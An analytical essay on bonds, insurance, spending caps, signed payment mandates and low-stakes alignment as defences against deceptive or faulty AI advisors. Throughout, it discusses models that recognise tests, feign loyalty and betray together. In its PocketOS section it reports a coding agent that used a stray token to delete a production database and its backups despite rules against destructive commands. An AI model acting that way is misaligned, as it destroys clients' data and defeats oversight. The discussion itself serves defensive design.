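Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected liability is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of about $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of harm he causes on average. A precaution that lowers the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point would save him $100 without insurance, but $500 in premiums with it if the insurer can see that he took it.

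If the insurer can't see how careful a policyholder is, he pays the same premium either way, and the insurer now bears the loss that gave him a reason to take care. Compulsory insurance can therefore make him less careful than he was before. In Shavell's 1986 model, a person with full compulsory cover takes no care at all if the insurer can't observe him.

### What a developer's bond changes

Suppose the family firm replaces its accountant with an AI advisor, and the AI's developer posts a $500,000 bond that it forfeits if anyone proves the AI dishonest. The AI has no more to lose than before, but the developer now has a reason to test it. Suppose a round of tests costs $20,000 and would cut the chance that the AI betrays the firm from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If a betrayal would cost the firm $500,000, the tests are worth $30,000 to the firm. If the developer would lose its bond in 80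 per cent of betrayals, the tests save the developer $24,000 on average, so it runs them. With a $300,000 bond, the tests would save it only $14,400, so it would not run them.

The developer's bond should equal the client's loss divided by the chance of proving the betrayal. The accountant's bond had to outweigh what he could gain by cheating, but a developer usually gains nothing when its AI betrays a client. Here the developer's bond comes to $625,000, which makes the tests worth as much to the developer as to the client.

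Some developers might gain from a betrayal, for example by training an AI to recommend the developer's own investments. Such a developer is in the accountant's position, so the original formula applies. A developer's bond deters most directly in this case, because the party planning the betrayal would lose the bond.

A bond can also screen out careless developers. If the firm's business is worth $25,000 a year to a developer, and the developer thinks its untested AI has a 10 per cent chance of betraying the firm that year, it expects to lose $40,000 of its $500,000 bond and turns the job down. A developer whose tests have brought the risk down to 4 per cent expects to lose $16,000 and accepts. This works only if careless developers know that they are careless, because one that wrongly believes its AI is safe will post the bond too.

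A deceptive model can fool even a careful developer. If the model passes every test because it is waiting for a larger opportunity, its developer sees the same results as it would from a loyal model and posts the bond in good faith. Loyal and deceptive models are then equally likely to come with a bond, so the bond, like the accountant's clean record, gives the client no evidence about whether the model is loyal. It shows only what the developer believes. The client can still recover its money, and the developer has a continuing reason to look for better tests and to watch the AI after selling it.

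### An insurer that reads the logs

In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2026) propose that specialist insurers, which could themselves be AI agents, post bonds for the agents that do the work. An agent that wants valuable jobs first buys a policy. The insurer locks up a bond linked to the agent's identity and charges a premium that depends on the agent's code, past behaviour and safeguards. The agent may also have to put up a smaller sum of its own, called a deductible. It then shows clients proof of its cover, and they can insist on a minimum amount of cover or a particular insurer.

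A client who suffers a loss files a claim with evidence and a small deposit. If the insurer refuses to pay, the client can post a further deposit, which the insurer has to match, and an outside verifier decides between them. The loser forfeits its deposit. A client with a valid claim receives compensation from the insurer's bond.

In return for cover, the agent lets the insurer read its private logs. A secure area of the processor can protect the logs, so the insurer can check them without the agent publishing its clients' business. Several insurers can divide the work. One might test whether people can trick the agent into breaking its rules, and another might check the limits on its digital wallet. A master insurer would rely on both checks when it posts the main bond.

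Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour by everyone is an equilibrium under three conditions. Wronged clients must find it worthwhile to pursue their claims, the insurer's bond must cover the client's loss, and

agent's deductible + value of its future business > its gain from cheating

This is the no-betrayal condition with p equal to 1, because the proof assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. The condition does not include the insurer's bond. If an agent can gain $6,000 by cheating, has posted a $500 deductible and expects $4,000 of future business, it will cheat. It would still cheat if the insurer raised its own bond from $10,000 to $10 million. To deter the agent, the insurer would have to raise the deductible to more than $2,000.

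Insurance may still increase how much future business an agent would lose by cheating. If every insurer refuses to cover an agent after one proven betrayal, the agent loses all the clients who insist on cover, not just the one it cheated. But this requires insurers to share what they know and to stop the operator from returning under a new name.

Reading the logs may protect clients more than the bond does, because an insurer can combine records from many clients. Suppose an agent skims $10 from each trade, and luck typically moves the result of a trade by $200. A client with 100 trades knows its average result only to within about $20, so it can't detect the missing $10. An insurer with logs of 10,000 trades knows the average to within about $2 and would notice, provided it knew what an honest agent would have earned. This raises p, the chance of detection, which strengthens every other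 penalty.

But a log records an agent's actions and not its reasons, so slightly biased advice may look normal. Hu and Chen also warn that insurers might collude with agents and attackers can sometimes extract data from secure processors. They describe their proposal as a design pattern and did not test it in a market.

### Insuring the money an agent handles

The Agentic Risk Standard, set out in *Quantifying Trust*, combines insurance with the escrow that holds an agent's fee. In the paper's example, a user named Andy wants to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars. He and the agent agree on a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. Before the agent can access the $10, an underwriter prices the risk and offers to cover it if Andy pays a $0.20 premium and the agent posts $1 of collateral. If either refuses, Andy can cancel the job or sign a statement that he accepts the whole risk.

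If the bank's receipt shows that the agent failed, Andy gets his fee back and the underwriter pays for the loss up to an agreed limit. The agent forfeits its collateral if the agreement penalises that kind of failure. An AI assistant acting for Andy can't release his money unless Andy or the underwriter also approves.

In the paper's simulation, the underwriter sets the premium by the formula

premium = chance of failure × (sum at risk − collateral) × (1 + loading)

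The loading is a mark-up for the underwriter's costs, capital and profit. On a $1,000 job with a 10 per cent chance of failure and $400 of collateral, the premium is $60 with no loading and $96 with a loading of 0.6.

The simulation covered 5,000 jobs. Half were worth less than about $55, but a few were very large, and the average chance of failure was 15 per cent. Users estimated the risk from a noisy sample of 100 past jobs and bought cover if it cost less than the loss they expected. The more collateral the underwriter demanded, the more often providers refused to post it. Half of the users whose provider refused went ahead without cover.

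With no loading, users bought cover for 44.6 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter became insolvent. At a loading of 1.0, which doubles the premium, the underwriter stayed solvent, but users bought cover for only 12.6 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 per cent. A loading of 0.1 was enough to keep it solvent.

Both percentages overstate the benefit, because the paper's measure of loss leaves out the premiums users paid. On the $1,000 job above, a user with cover pays $60 to avoid an average loss of $100. The simulation counts this as a saving of $100, but the user is only $40 better off on average.

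In the simulation, agents never decide to cheat. Jobs fail at random, and an agent's collateral doesn't affect the probability of failure. The results therefore show who pays for failures, not whether collateral makes agents more honest. Failures fell by 12 to 23 per cent, depending on the loading, but only because riskier providers refused to post collateral more often and some of their jobs did not go ahead.

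The runs in which the underwriter misjudged the risk are the most relevant to a deceptive model. When it mistook every bad job for a good one, it charged so little that users bought cover for 82 per cent of jobs, and it ended up 67,483 in debt. An underwriter deceived by a model would be in the same position, with low prices and many customers until the model began to cheat. The paper identifies pricing risk, rather than handling payments, as the main obstacle.

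### Who should receive a forfeited bond?

Both designs compensate the injured client. The Agentic Risk Standard puts forfeited collateral towards the client's loss, and the underwriter pays the rest. Hu and Chen's design pays the client from the insurer's bond and possibly from the agent's deductible.

As of September 2026, ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard for AI agents, had not settled whether a developer or insurer can post an agent's bond, according to Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026). People discussing the draft had largely agreed that providers should post bonds, but the designs they were considering would burn (destroy) the money from a forfeited bond. Moonbeam, which plans to sell guarantees for such jobs, argues that the money should go to the client, up to the amount of damage the client can prove. Clients could then deal with strangers, because they would get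 their money back if the work was bad.

The argument for burning the bond is that a client who can keep it has the same reason to make false accusations as the bookkeeper's employer had. Limiting the payment to proven damage helps, but a client can exaggerate the damage. A dishonest provider could also get its own bond back if one bond covers all its clients. It could post $10,000, cheat twenty clients, and have an accomplice pose as a twenty-first and file a large claim before the others do. A separate bond for each job would prevent this.

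Compensation and deterrence may also require different amounts. If a client can lose $10,000 and only a quarter of betrayals are detected, a developer's bond has to be $40,000 to deter betrayal. Paying $10,000 of a forfeited bond to the client and the other $30,000 to a charity that neither side controls would compensate the client without letting either side profit.

A bond posted by a developer or insurer has no effect unless clients ask for a ruling. Moonbeam reports that a participant in the ERC-8183 discussion counted twelve resolution requests across 96,475 registered agents. It concludes that payment must be conditional on checking, because people skip checks that are optional. Moonbeam had not yet put its own contracts into use when it published this argument.

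### What insurers were offering in late 2026

Most insurance for AI agents is accidental. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to these agents came from ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering an AI doesn't charge for the risk or inspect the AI, so such cover gives nobody a reason to be careful. The report's contributors include researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic and OpenAI, and its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents.

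Insurers have started to remove AI from their cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that roughly 82 per cent of US property and casualty policies are based on the organisation's forms. Some insurers, including Berkley, have gone further and excluded AI altogether from certain policies that cover company directors or professional mistakes.

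State regulators have approved insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) warns that this retreat could slow AI adoption and proposes policies to build an AI insurance market. Many businesses have lost cover without realising it. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) told insurance brokers in November that most of their clients had not checked their cover.

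A few companies now sell policies written for AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized American businesses takes effect on 1 January 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, leaking data or producing inaccurate output. It can cover the cost of investigating the incident, money the business could not recover, and charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop. It can also pay others' claims for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury or property damage.

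A policy like this suits cases where an agent sends a payment nobody approved. It is less clear that the policy would help the family firm if its AI recommended a bad investment and the owners approved it. The firm would have to show that the advice was inaccurate, not just unlucky, and that the policy covers that kind of loss.

Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, comes closer to the insurer that Shavell's argument requires. It plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Blocking actions would give Harbor some control over the agents, while an insurer that sends out a yearly questionnaire has almost none. But Harbor had only just raised $10 million, which limits how much it could pay out.

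Insurers may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people, so comparing them gives only suggestive evidence.

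### When every policyholder claims at once

Insurance normally works because few policyholders suffer a loss in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clients for $100,000 each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a total loss. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost never get more than 130, so $13 million is enough to pay them.

Suppose instead that all 10,000 clients use the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing for everyone at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but losses are zero in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails. An insurer that has kept $13 million can then pay each client only 1.3 cents on the dollar.

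This second case is closer to the real market, where three companies' models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why this case is harder to insure than a hurricane. A hurricane comes from outside and does more damage the stronger it is, which can be measured, whereas a fault in one model can reach every business using that model at once, without an outside event or an obvious scale for its severity.

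Deliberate betrayal could make this worse. If copies of a deceptive model are all waiting for the same kind of opportunity, they may show no faults until they act together, whereas ordinary faults may show up in a few clients' work first and give the developer time to fix them.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude risks of this kind that they can't bear, such as losses from the failure of an upstream model provider. This protects the insurer's solvency, but many businesses build their AI advisor on another company's model, and the exclusion could leave them without cover if that model turned out to be deceptive.

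### Limits on what an insurer can pay or know

Insurers can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $1 billion can lose no more than that in a $50 billion catastrophe, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover losses from AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They consider larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, almost uninsurable by private companies.

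An insurer's willingness to post a bond can also mislead people about the risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments that they could not properly assess. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, the guarantees made these investments more attractive and helped spread them around the world. Some of the insurers then needed bailouts.

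Past claims are a poor guide to pricing insurance for AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims involve agents that clients no longer use. A deceptive model waiting for an opportunity to cause harm would also have a clean claims record. Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums partly on tests of how an agent performs. For ordinary faults, this is better than relying on old claims, but a model that recognises the tests and behaves well during them would get a lower premium than its risk warrants.

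Another problem is misconduct that nobody can prove. A policy could avoid the need for proof by paying whenever an investment loses money, but the insurer would then be covering market losses as well as the advisor's misconduct. If an investment has a 10 per cent chance of losing $300,000 through bad luck alone, this guarantee would cost $30,000 before any allowance for dishonesty. The client would also have less reason to question the advice.

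### Compulsory cover and public money

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends requiring insurance for certain uses of AI. It also proposes strict liability for some AI harms, which would make a company pay even if nobody could prove it was careless. Together these would stop a nearly penniless firm from putting other people's money at risk without paying for that risk.

Shavell warns that compulsory cover weakens the incentive to be careful when the insurer can't see what the policyholder does. It also shuts out firms that would do more good than harm but can't afford the premium. And when insurers are refusing to cover AI, compulsory cover may amount to a ban. That might be reasonable for an AI that controls a power grid, but it would be hard to justify for one that helps a shop with its accounts.

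Governments could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of their own money. Shavell finds that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe how careful a developer is, because the developer still bears its own losses. But this requirement would exclude even more small firms and favour the few large developers that many clients already depend on.

For catastrophes too large to insure, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* proposes wider use of punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation for the harm done. A developer bankrupted by a disaster couldn't pay them, so courts would have to impose them after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. This could make developers more careful about faults that cause small accidents first, but if a model behaved perfectly until one large betrayal, courts would have no earlier accident to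 punish.

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers form a mutual, a company through which they would insure one another, as nuclear operators do. Each would have the expertise and a financial reason to inspect the others. But a mutual with so few large members spreads risk poorly, and rivals may not want to open their models to one another. Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside money. Investors would pay in advance and lose their money if a specified disaster happened, so the funds would be available when clients needed them. But the investors would have no control over the AI and would want a high return for a risk that nobody knows how to price.

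Beyond that, the money would have to come from governments. Trout and colleagues suggest a government backstop, which they think would also make private insurers confident enough to cover more of the risk. It could follow the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, under which reactor owners buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents up to a limit.

Supporters of a backstop point to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Rosanes recounts in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the attacks caused more than $40 billion of insured losses, and that insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI disaster causes about $100 billion of direct damage, insurers withdraw, and the wider economy loses several trillion dollars. Rosanes notes that some people in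 the industry think such warnings are overstated, given AIUC's interest in selling cover.

The main objection is that a limit on developers' liability would make them judgment-proof by law. Suppose a developer has to pay at most $10 billion for a $100 billion disaster. A precaution that makes the disaster a tenth of a percentage point less likely is worth $100 million to the public but only $10 million to the developer, so the developer would refuse to spend $20 million on it. The government could make such precautions a condition of its support, but only if it knew which ones worked. To find out whether a precaution works against a deceptive model, the government would need a test that the model could not recognise as a test, and the developer may not have one either.

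## How can stakes be limited when the advisor is an AI?

A stake cap limits the client's loss whether the AI is loyal, deceptive or simply wrong. If the AI can spend at most $100, its spending can cost the client at most $100. Unlike a bond, a cap requires no assets, no knowledge of the AI's preferences and no punishment. It works equally well when a criminal tricks an honest AI into making a payment.

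Caps are also easier to impose on software than on people. An accountant can walk into a bank or forge a signature, whereas an AI can act only through the accounts, tools and passwords it can access. A client can withhold most of these, or run the AI on a computer with no outside connection and wipe the computer every night. But an AI can make thousands of decisions while its client is asleep, and many copies can work at once, so it may need stricter limits than a person would.

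### Errors small enough to train away

If each mistake does little harm, a developer can find the mistakes and train the AI to stop making them before the harm adds up. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned this idea into a research problem in *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021), where alignment means getting an AI to act as people intend. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the AI.

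Suppose an AI approves refunds of up to $10, and its developer retrains it after every 100 decisions. If the AI behaves well for a year and then starts paying fraudsters, it can give away at most $1,000 before the next retraining. A deceptive AI has little reason to wait for a better opportunity, because no later refund can exceed $10. Retraining also limits the loss even if the prospect of it doesn't deter the AI.

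Christiano states the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before the developer can retrain it on the first of them. The damage possible before retraining is then ρk. Over T decisions, the AI should do worse than an aligned one by no more than

constant × ρk√T

In the refund example, ρk is $1,000. If the constant is 1, the formula allows a total loss of $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 each. Over 100 million decisions it allows $10 million, or 10 cents each. The average allowed loss keeps shrinking because √T grows more slowly than T. The formula is little use early on, because over the first 10,000 decisions it allows a loss of $100,000, which is what the AI would lose by making the worst possible choice every time.

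The argument assumes that the training works and that no AI can quickly corrupt its own training or take control away from people. The mathematical guarantee covers only convex problems, a simple class that does not include training a neural network. Christiano expected something similar to hold in practice and knew of no experiments that suggested otherwise.

The hardest assumption to meet for advice is that somebody can score each decision. Christiano first assumes perfect scores, then concedes that nobody could compute them, partly because some consequences take years to appear. The accountant's property company could pay false rent for eight years before it ran out of money. An AI that made 50 decisions a day would make 146,000 in that time, and even at $10 each they could cost $1.46 million. If nobody can recognise bad advice, the developer can't train the AI to avoid it.

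Christiano proposes solving the low-stakes case first because doing so separates the problem of scoring decisions well from the problem of preventing rare disasters. He does not argue that the world is low-stakes.

### A safety argument based on debate

Developers might get better scores by having AIs criticise each other. In debate training, two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides who is right, and the winner is rewarded. This is meant to help a person who could not check the answer alone recognise which side has exposed a flaw.

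*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company could argue that an AI trained through debate is safe enough to do AI research. The argument rests on four claims: that the AI has learned to debate well, that good debaters are mostly honest, that continued training keeps the remaining errors rare once the AI is in use, and that these rare errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome. The last two claims depend on the stakes being low.

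The company therefore limits what the AI can affect. One copy works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person one to two weeks to answer, and it works for perhaps 12 hours before sending back a report. The developers then reset the data centre. The report goes through several debates about whether it is true, and the developers use it only if it passes them all. A second copy advises the developers but can't run any code.

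The resets limit how many bad actions can build on one another. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that the AI places its errors where they do the most harm. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions between resets and one in 1,000 is an error. It would then take about ten bad actions, which is safe if a disaster requires at least 50. If one action in 100 were an error, it would take about 100 bad actions, and the safety argument would fail.

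Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make this argument convincingly. For example, nobody knows how to show that an AI has not held back its best arguments during training. They also say the argument fails if a few errors could cause great harm, because retraining would come too late. The company would then need evidence that the AI was not faking good behaviour, which a clean record can't provide.

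### Spending limits and signed mandates

Companies that let AI agents pay for things already cap what the agents can spend. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for such payments. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts a list of conditions, and the user approves it on a screen that no AI controls. The user's signature turns the list into an "open mandate". When the agent finds tickets, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase. The seller and the company that supplies the payment details each check that the purchase meets the user's conditions.

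Ordinary code, not a language model, has to do the checking because the protocol's designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. They also recommend that a mandate expire as soon as the agent has had time to finish the task. A seller that isn't sure what the user wanted can ask the user to come back and confirm.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a user can cap the amount of a single payment, set a total budget for repeated ones, and restrict the agent to certain sellers. Restricting sellers matters because an agent can stay within its budget and still buy something nobody approved. In an example from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, but the agent finds a cheaper quote elsewhere and takes it.

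The protocol forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until the seller or payment company has rejected the last one. But a deceptive agent could ignore this rule and take the same mandate to several sellers, so the company that supplies the payment details should keep its own count of what the agent has spent.

Separate budgets can also add up to more than the client intended. In Dakota's payment software, each approved payee has its own budget unless the client also sets a ceiling on the total. An agent that can pay each of 20 suppliers $500 can spend $10,000. Dakota therefore does not let anyone add a payee to an existing mandate that has no overall ceiling.

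Many companies already require human approval for payments. PYMNTS reports that 57 per cent of the chief financial officers in one survey require two approvals or a confirming phone call before money goes out. JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with card details that its customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers want to make the final click themselves.

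### AgentValve

These limits protect one client from one agent. But in an open market, a thief can create thousands of fake agents and collect a small payment through each. AgentValve, a system that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, caps the total that honest clients can lose to all of them.

AgentValve represents trust as a network of one-way links, each with a limit in money. Suppose agent E wants to pay $5 to provider C, whom it has never dealt with. E trusts B for up to $10, and B trusts C for up to $10. E's software finds the route through B and submits it to a smart contract. The contract checks that every link on the route has at least $5 of unused trust. It then sends the money to C and reserves $5 on each link, so that nobody can use the same trust to support another payment at the same time. If no route has enough trust, the contract refuses the payment.

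E then reports how the job went, and the contract updates the links.

| E's report | The $5 reserved on each link | E's direct trust in C |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Becomes available again | Rises by $5 |
| Neutral, or no report by the deadline | Becomes available again | No change |
| Bad | Disappears for good | No change |

A thief can't get around the limit by creating false identities. Suppose honest agents have only two links to the thief's group, each worth $10. The thief can add thousands of identities that trust one another for millions of dollars, but every payment from an honest agent to any of them has to cross one of those two links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any moment.

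A newcomer can get its first link from one of the network's founding members by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. A thief who pays $100 for $100 of trust, steals $100 and gets a bad report gains nothing.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 false identities, on a network built from real Ethereum transactions and on artificial ones. Two simpler rules, which set payments by counting good reviews or adding up their value, allowed 10,000 times as much exposure with 10,000 false identities as with one. Under AgentValve, the exposure stayed the same. This result is mathematically guaranteed, so the tests mainly show that the software works as intended. Nobody has yet tested it against real thieves.

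Approving a payment over one direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer. The fee is trivial for a $1,000 job but expensive for a 50-cent one.

The system also blocks honest payments. On the 1,055-member network built from Ethereum data, the strictest settings in one comparison let through 13 per cent of sample payments, and the loosest let through half. Most of the rest could not go through at any setting because the members did not trust one another enough. In an artificial market with 8,192 well-connected members, the loosest settings let every payment through.

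AgentValve does much less to stop someone who earns trust in order to betray it. Zhang and colleagues point out that their limit applies to one moment, not to losses over time, and that good reports raise it. If each payment uses all of a client's direct trust in a provider, every good report doubles that trust, so ten good jobs would raise it from $100 to $102,400. In the earlier two-job example, any rise of more than 2.6 per cent gave an enemy a reason to wait. A client could fix this by limiting how fast trust grows.

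Buyers must also notice before the deadline that the advice was bad. If they don't, the contract restores the trust and the advisor can cheat again. A longer deadline would help, but it would tie up trust needed for other payments.

### Ten thousand copies

Suppose an AI advisor can spend at most $100 per decision, makes 50 decisions a day, and can misbehave for three days before anyone notices. One copy can then lose $15,000. If 10,000 copies are at work and all of them misbehave at once, the total is

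$100 × 50 × 3 × 10,000 = $150 million

Copies of one AI model share the same weights, so they may all respond to an opportunity for dishonesty in the same way, whereas human advisors seldom all turn dishonest at the same time.

A cap on the combined spending of all the copies would reduce the possible loss. If the average decision normally costs $20, the copies spend $10 million a day between them. A cap just above that would cut the possible loss over three days from $150 million to about $30 million. A much lower cap would block honest business. Faster detection would help more. If the developer spotted the problem and stopped every copy within an hour, the loss would be at most about $420,000, provided the copies spread their spending evenly over the day.

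Clients can detect misbehaviour faster when many copies of an AI advisor misbehave. If a client has a one-in-1,000 chance of noticing any one bad decision, a single copy has only a 14 per cent chance of being caught within three days. If 10,000 copies misbehave, about ten clients will notice after each copy's first bad decision. The developer can then correct every copy by retraining one model, if it can reliably update them all.

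This works only if those ten clients report to the same place and somebody there sees the pattern. Each client can cap its own losses, but none of them can see or limit the total. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from many organisations deal with one another, some failures are outside any single organisation's control. The developer, or a payment network that serves many clients, is better placed to set a combined cap.

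### The deletion at PocketOS

A spending limit also doesn't prevent harm that the AI can cause without spending money. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about what a coding agent did to the company on 24 April 2026.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A password problem stopped it during a routine task on a test version of the system, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required a token, a kind of digital key, which it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent sent one command, which deleted the live database and its attached backups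 within nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. At that point the latest backup he could use was three months old. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered everything.

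A deceptive agent with the same token could have done the same damage, though nothing suggests that this one meant any harm. A spending limit of $1 would have stopped neither agent. Written instructions also didn't stop this one. Crane writes that its rules prohibited destructive commands unless requested, and he concludes that such rules are only advisory.

The best reply is to limit what an agent can do as well as what it can spend. A token that could only change web addresses could not have deleted a database. Crane and Railway disagree about whether such a token was available to him. Crane says every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the agent more access than the job needed.

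Permissions are harder to set than spending limits because they have no common unit. A client can compare $100 with $1,000, but may not know which of 50 permissions could ruin the business. It's safer to start with none and add each one when a task needs it, but this is slow, and people in a hurry tend to grant too many.

### Choices nobody can undo

Christiano's argument depends on developers correcting an AI before anything irreversible happens. Deletions, surgery and the release of secrets can all be irreversible. If an AI publishes a client's medical records, for example, retraining it will not make them private again.

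A delay can sometimes make a choice reversible. Before the PocketOS incident, anyone who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion ordered by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough. A delay has to last longer than the client takes to notice the problem. If the agent had deleted old tax records that nobody opened until the following spring, 48 hours would have been too short.

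Delay doesn't help when the action can't wait or can't be reversed, as with a leaked secret. The client must then have someone check the decision first or keep the AI out of it, for example by withholding records that the AI could leak.

### Harm in many small pieces

Even if every decision is small and reversible, the damage can build up. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen gradually, over thousands of days. An AI could still do great harm there if people did not understand the changes it was making. Things would deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" rather than through a sudden takeover.

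An informal note, *low vs high stakes alignment*, describes a catastrophe that requires 100 preconditions, none of which does any harm alone. An AI could satisfy 99 of them without harming anyone. Christiano's definition does not count this as low-stakes, because ρ has to cover the hundredth step, which does as much harm as the whole catastrophe. But a client who looked only at the harm each step had done so far would think the stakes were low until the end.

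The note suggests treating each precondition as harmful in itself. If the catastrophe would cost $100 million, each of the 100 steps would count as $1 million, and an AI with a $100 limit could not take any of them without approval. This works well when people know the preconditions. A bank could treat opening an account in a new name as a costly act because fraud so often starts that way. The approach does little against a plan that nobody has thought of.

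Resets give some protection against unknown plans. If the developers wipe the data centre every 12 hours, an AI with a 100-step plan has to complete it in one session or hide its progress in the reports it sends out. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debate about individual reports might miss errors that are harmful only in combination, and they were still working on a way to catch them.

### Advice that changes what people believe

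An AI advisor can have great influence without ever spending or deleting anything. Suppose 10 million voters ask the same AI about an election, and its answers change the vote of one in 500. That moves 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. No voter has lost any money, and each got an answer that seemed reasonable. Retraining the AI afterwards would not change the result or what people had come to believe.

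One way to limit the stakes is to restrict the subjects an AI advises on. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements from their research setting, and say that the copy that advises developers needs a separate safety argument. That argument would have to cover persuasion, misleading advice and overreliance on the AI. A general-purpose advisor can't avoid value judgements so easily, because people want help with them.

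A better reply is that influence on this scale leaves evidence. Auditors could collect 40,000 real answers to questions for which a neutral AI would name each party equally often. If the AI were neutral, the share favouring one party would usually fall within half a percentage point of 50 per cent, so a tilt of one point would stand out. Because the answers would come from real conversations, the AI would have no test to recognise. The auditors would need users' permission to read their conversations and would have to agree on what counts as a neutral answer, which is difficult for many political questions.

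Society can also limit how many people depend on one model. If the 10 million voters were split evenly among ten unrelated AIs, a slanted one would reach a million of them and move 2,000 votes. But this would cap the developer's market share, and neither the developer nor its customers have much reason to want that.

### What a client gives up

Limiting an AI to small decisions costs more as its advice gets better. If its advice improves the outcome of a decision by 3 per cent, it is worth $3 on a $100 decision and $30,000 on a $1 million decision.

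Having a person approve the large decisions recovers some of that value, but approval takes time. If the 10,000 copies make 500,000 decisions a day and 2 per cent of them need approval, people have to review 10,000 a day. At two minutes each, that would take 42 people working full time, and two minutes is too short to examine a complicated investment.

Developers can limit the stakes by restricting what an AI can affect until they have checked its results. The work itself can still be difficult and important. For instance, an AI in a data centre could do weeks of skilled research in a single session under this restriction. The approach works well where checking is much easier than doing the work. A company could accept a design for a cheaper engine part from an AI it didn't trust at all, then build one and test it until it broke.

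Limiting the stakes works badly for a large, urgent decision that nobody else can judge. The client then has to forgo the AI's help or accept the risk. One client might reasonably accept a small chance of losing $500,000. But if 10,000 clients do so with copies of the same model, they could all lose at once, for a total of $5 billion.
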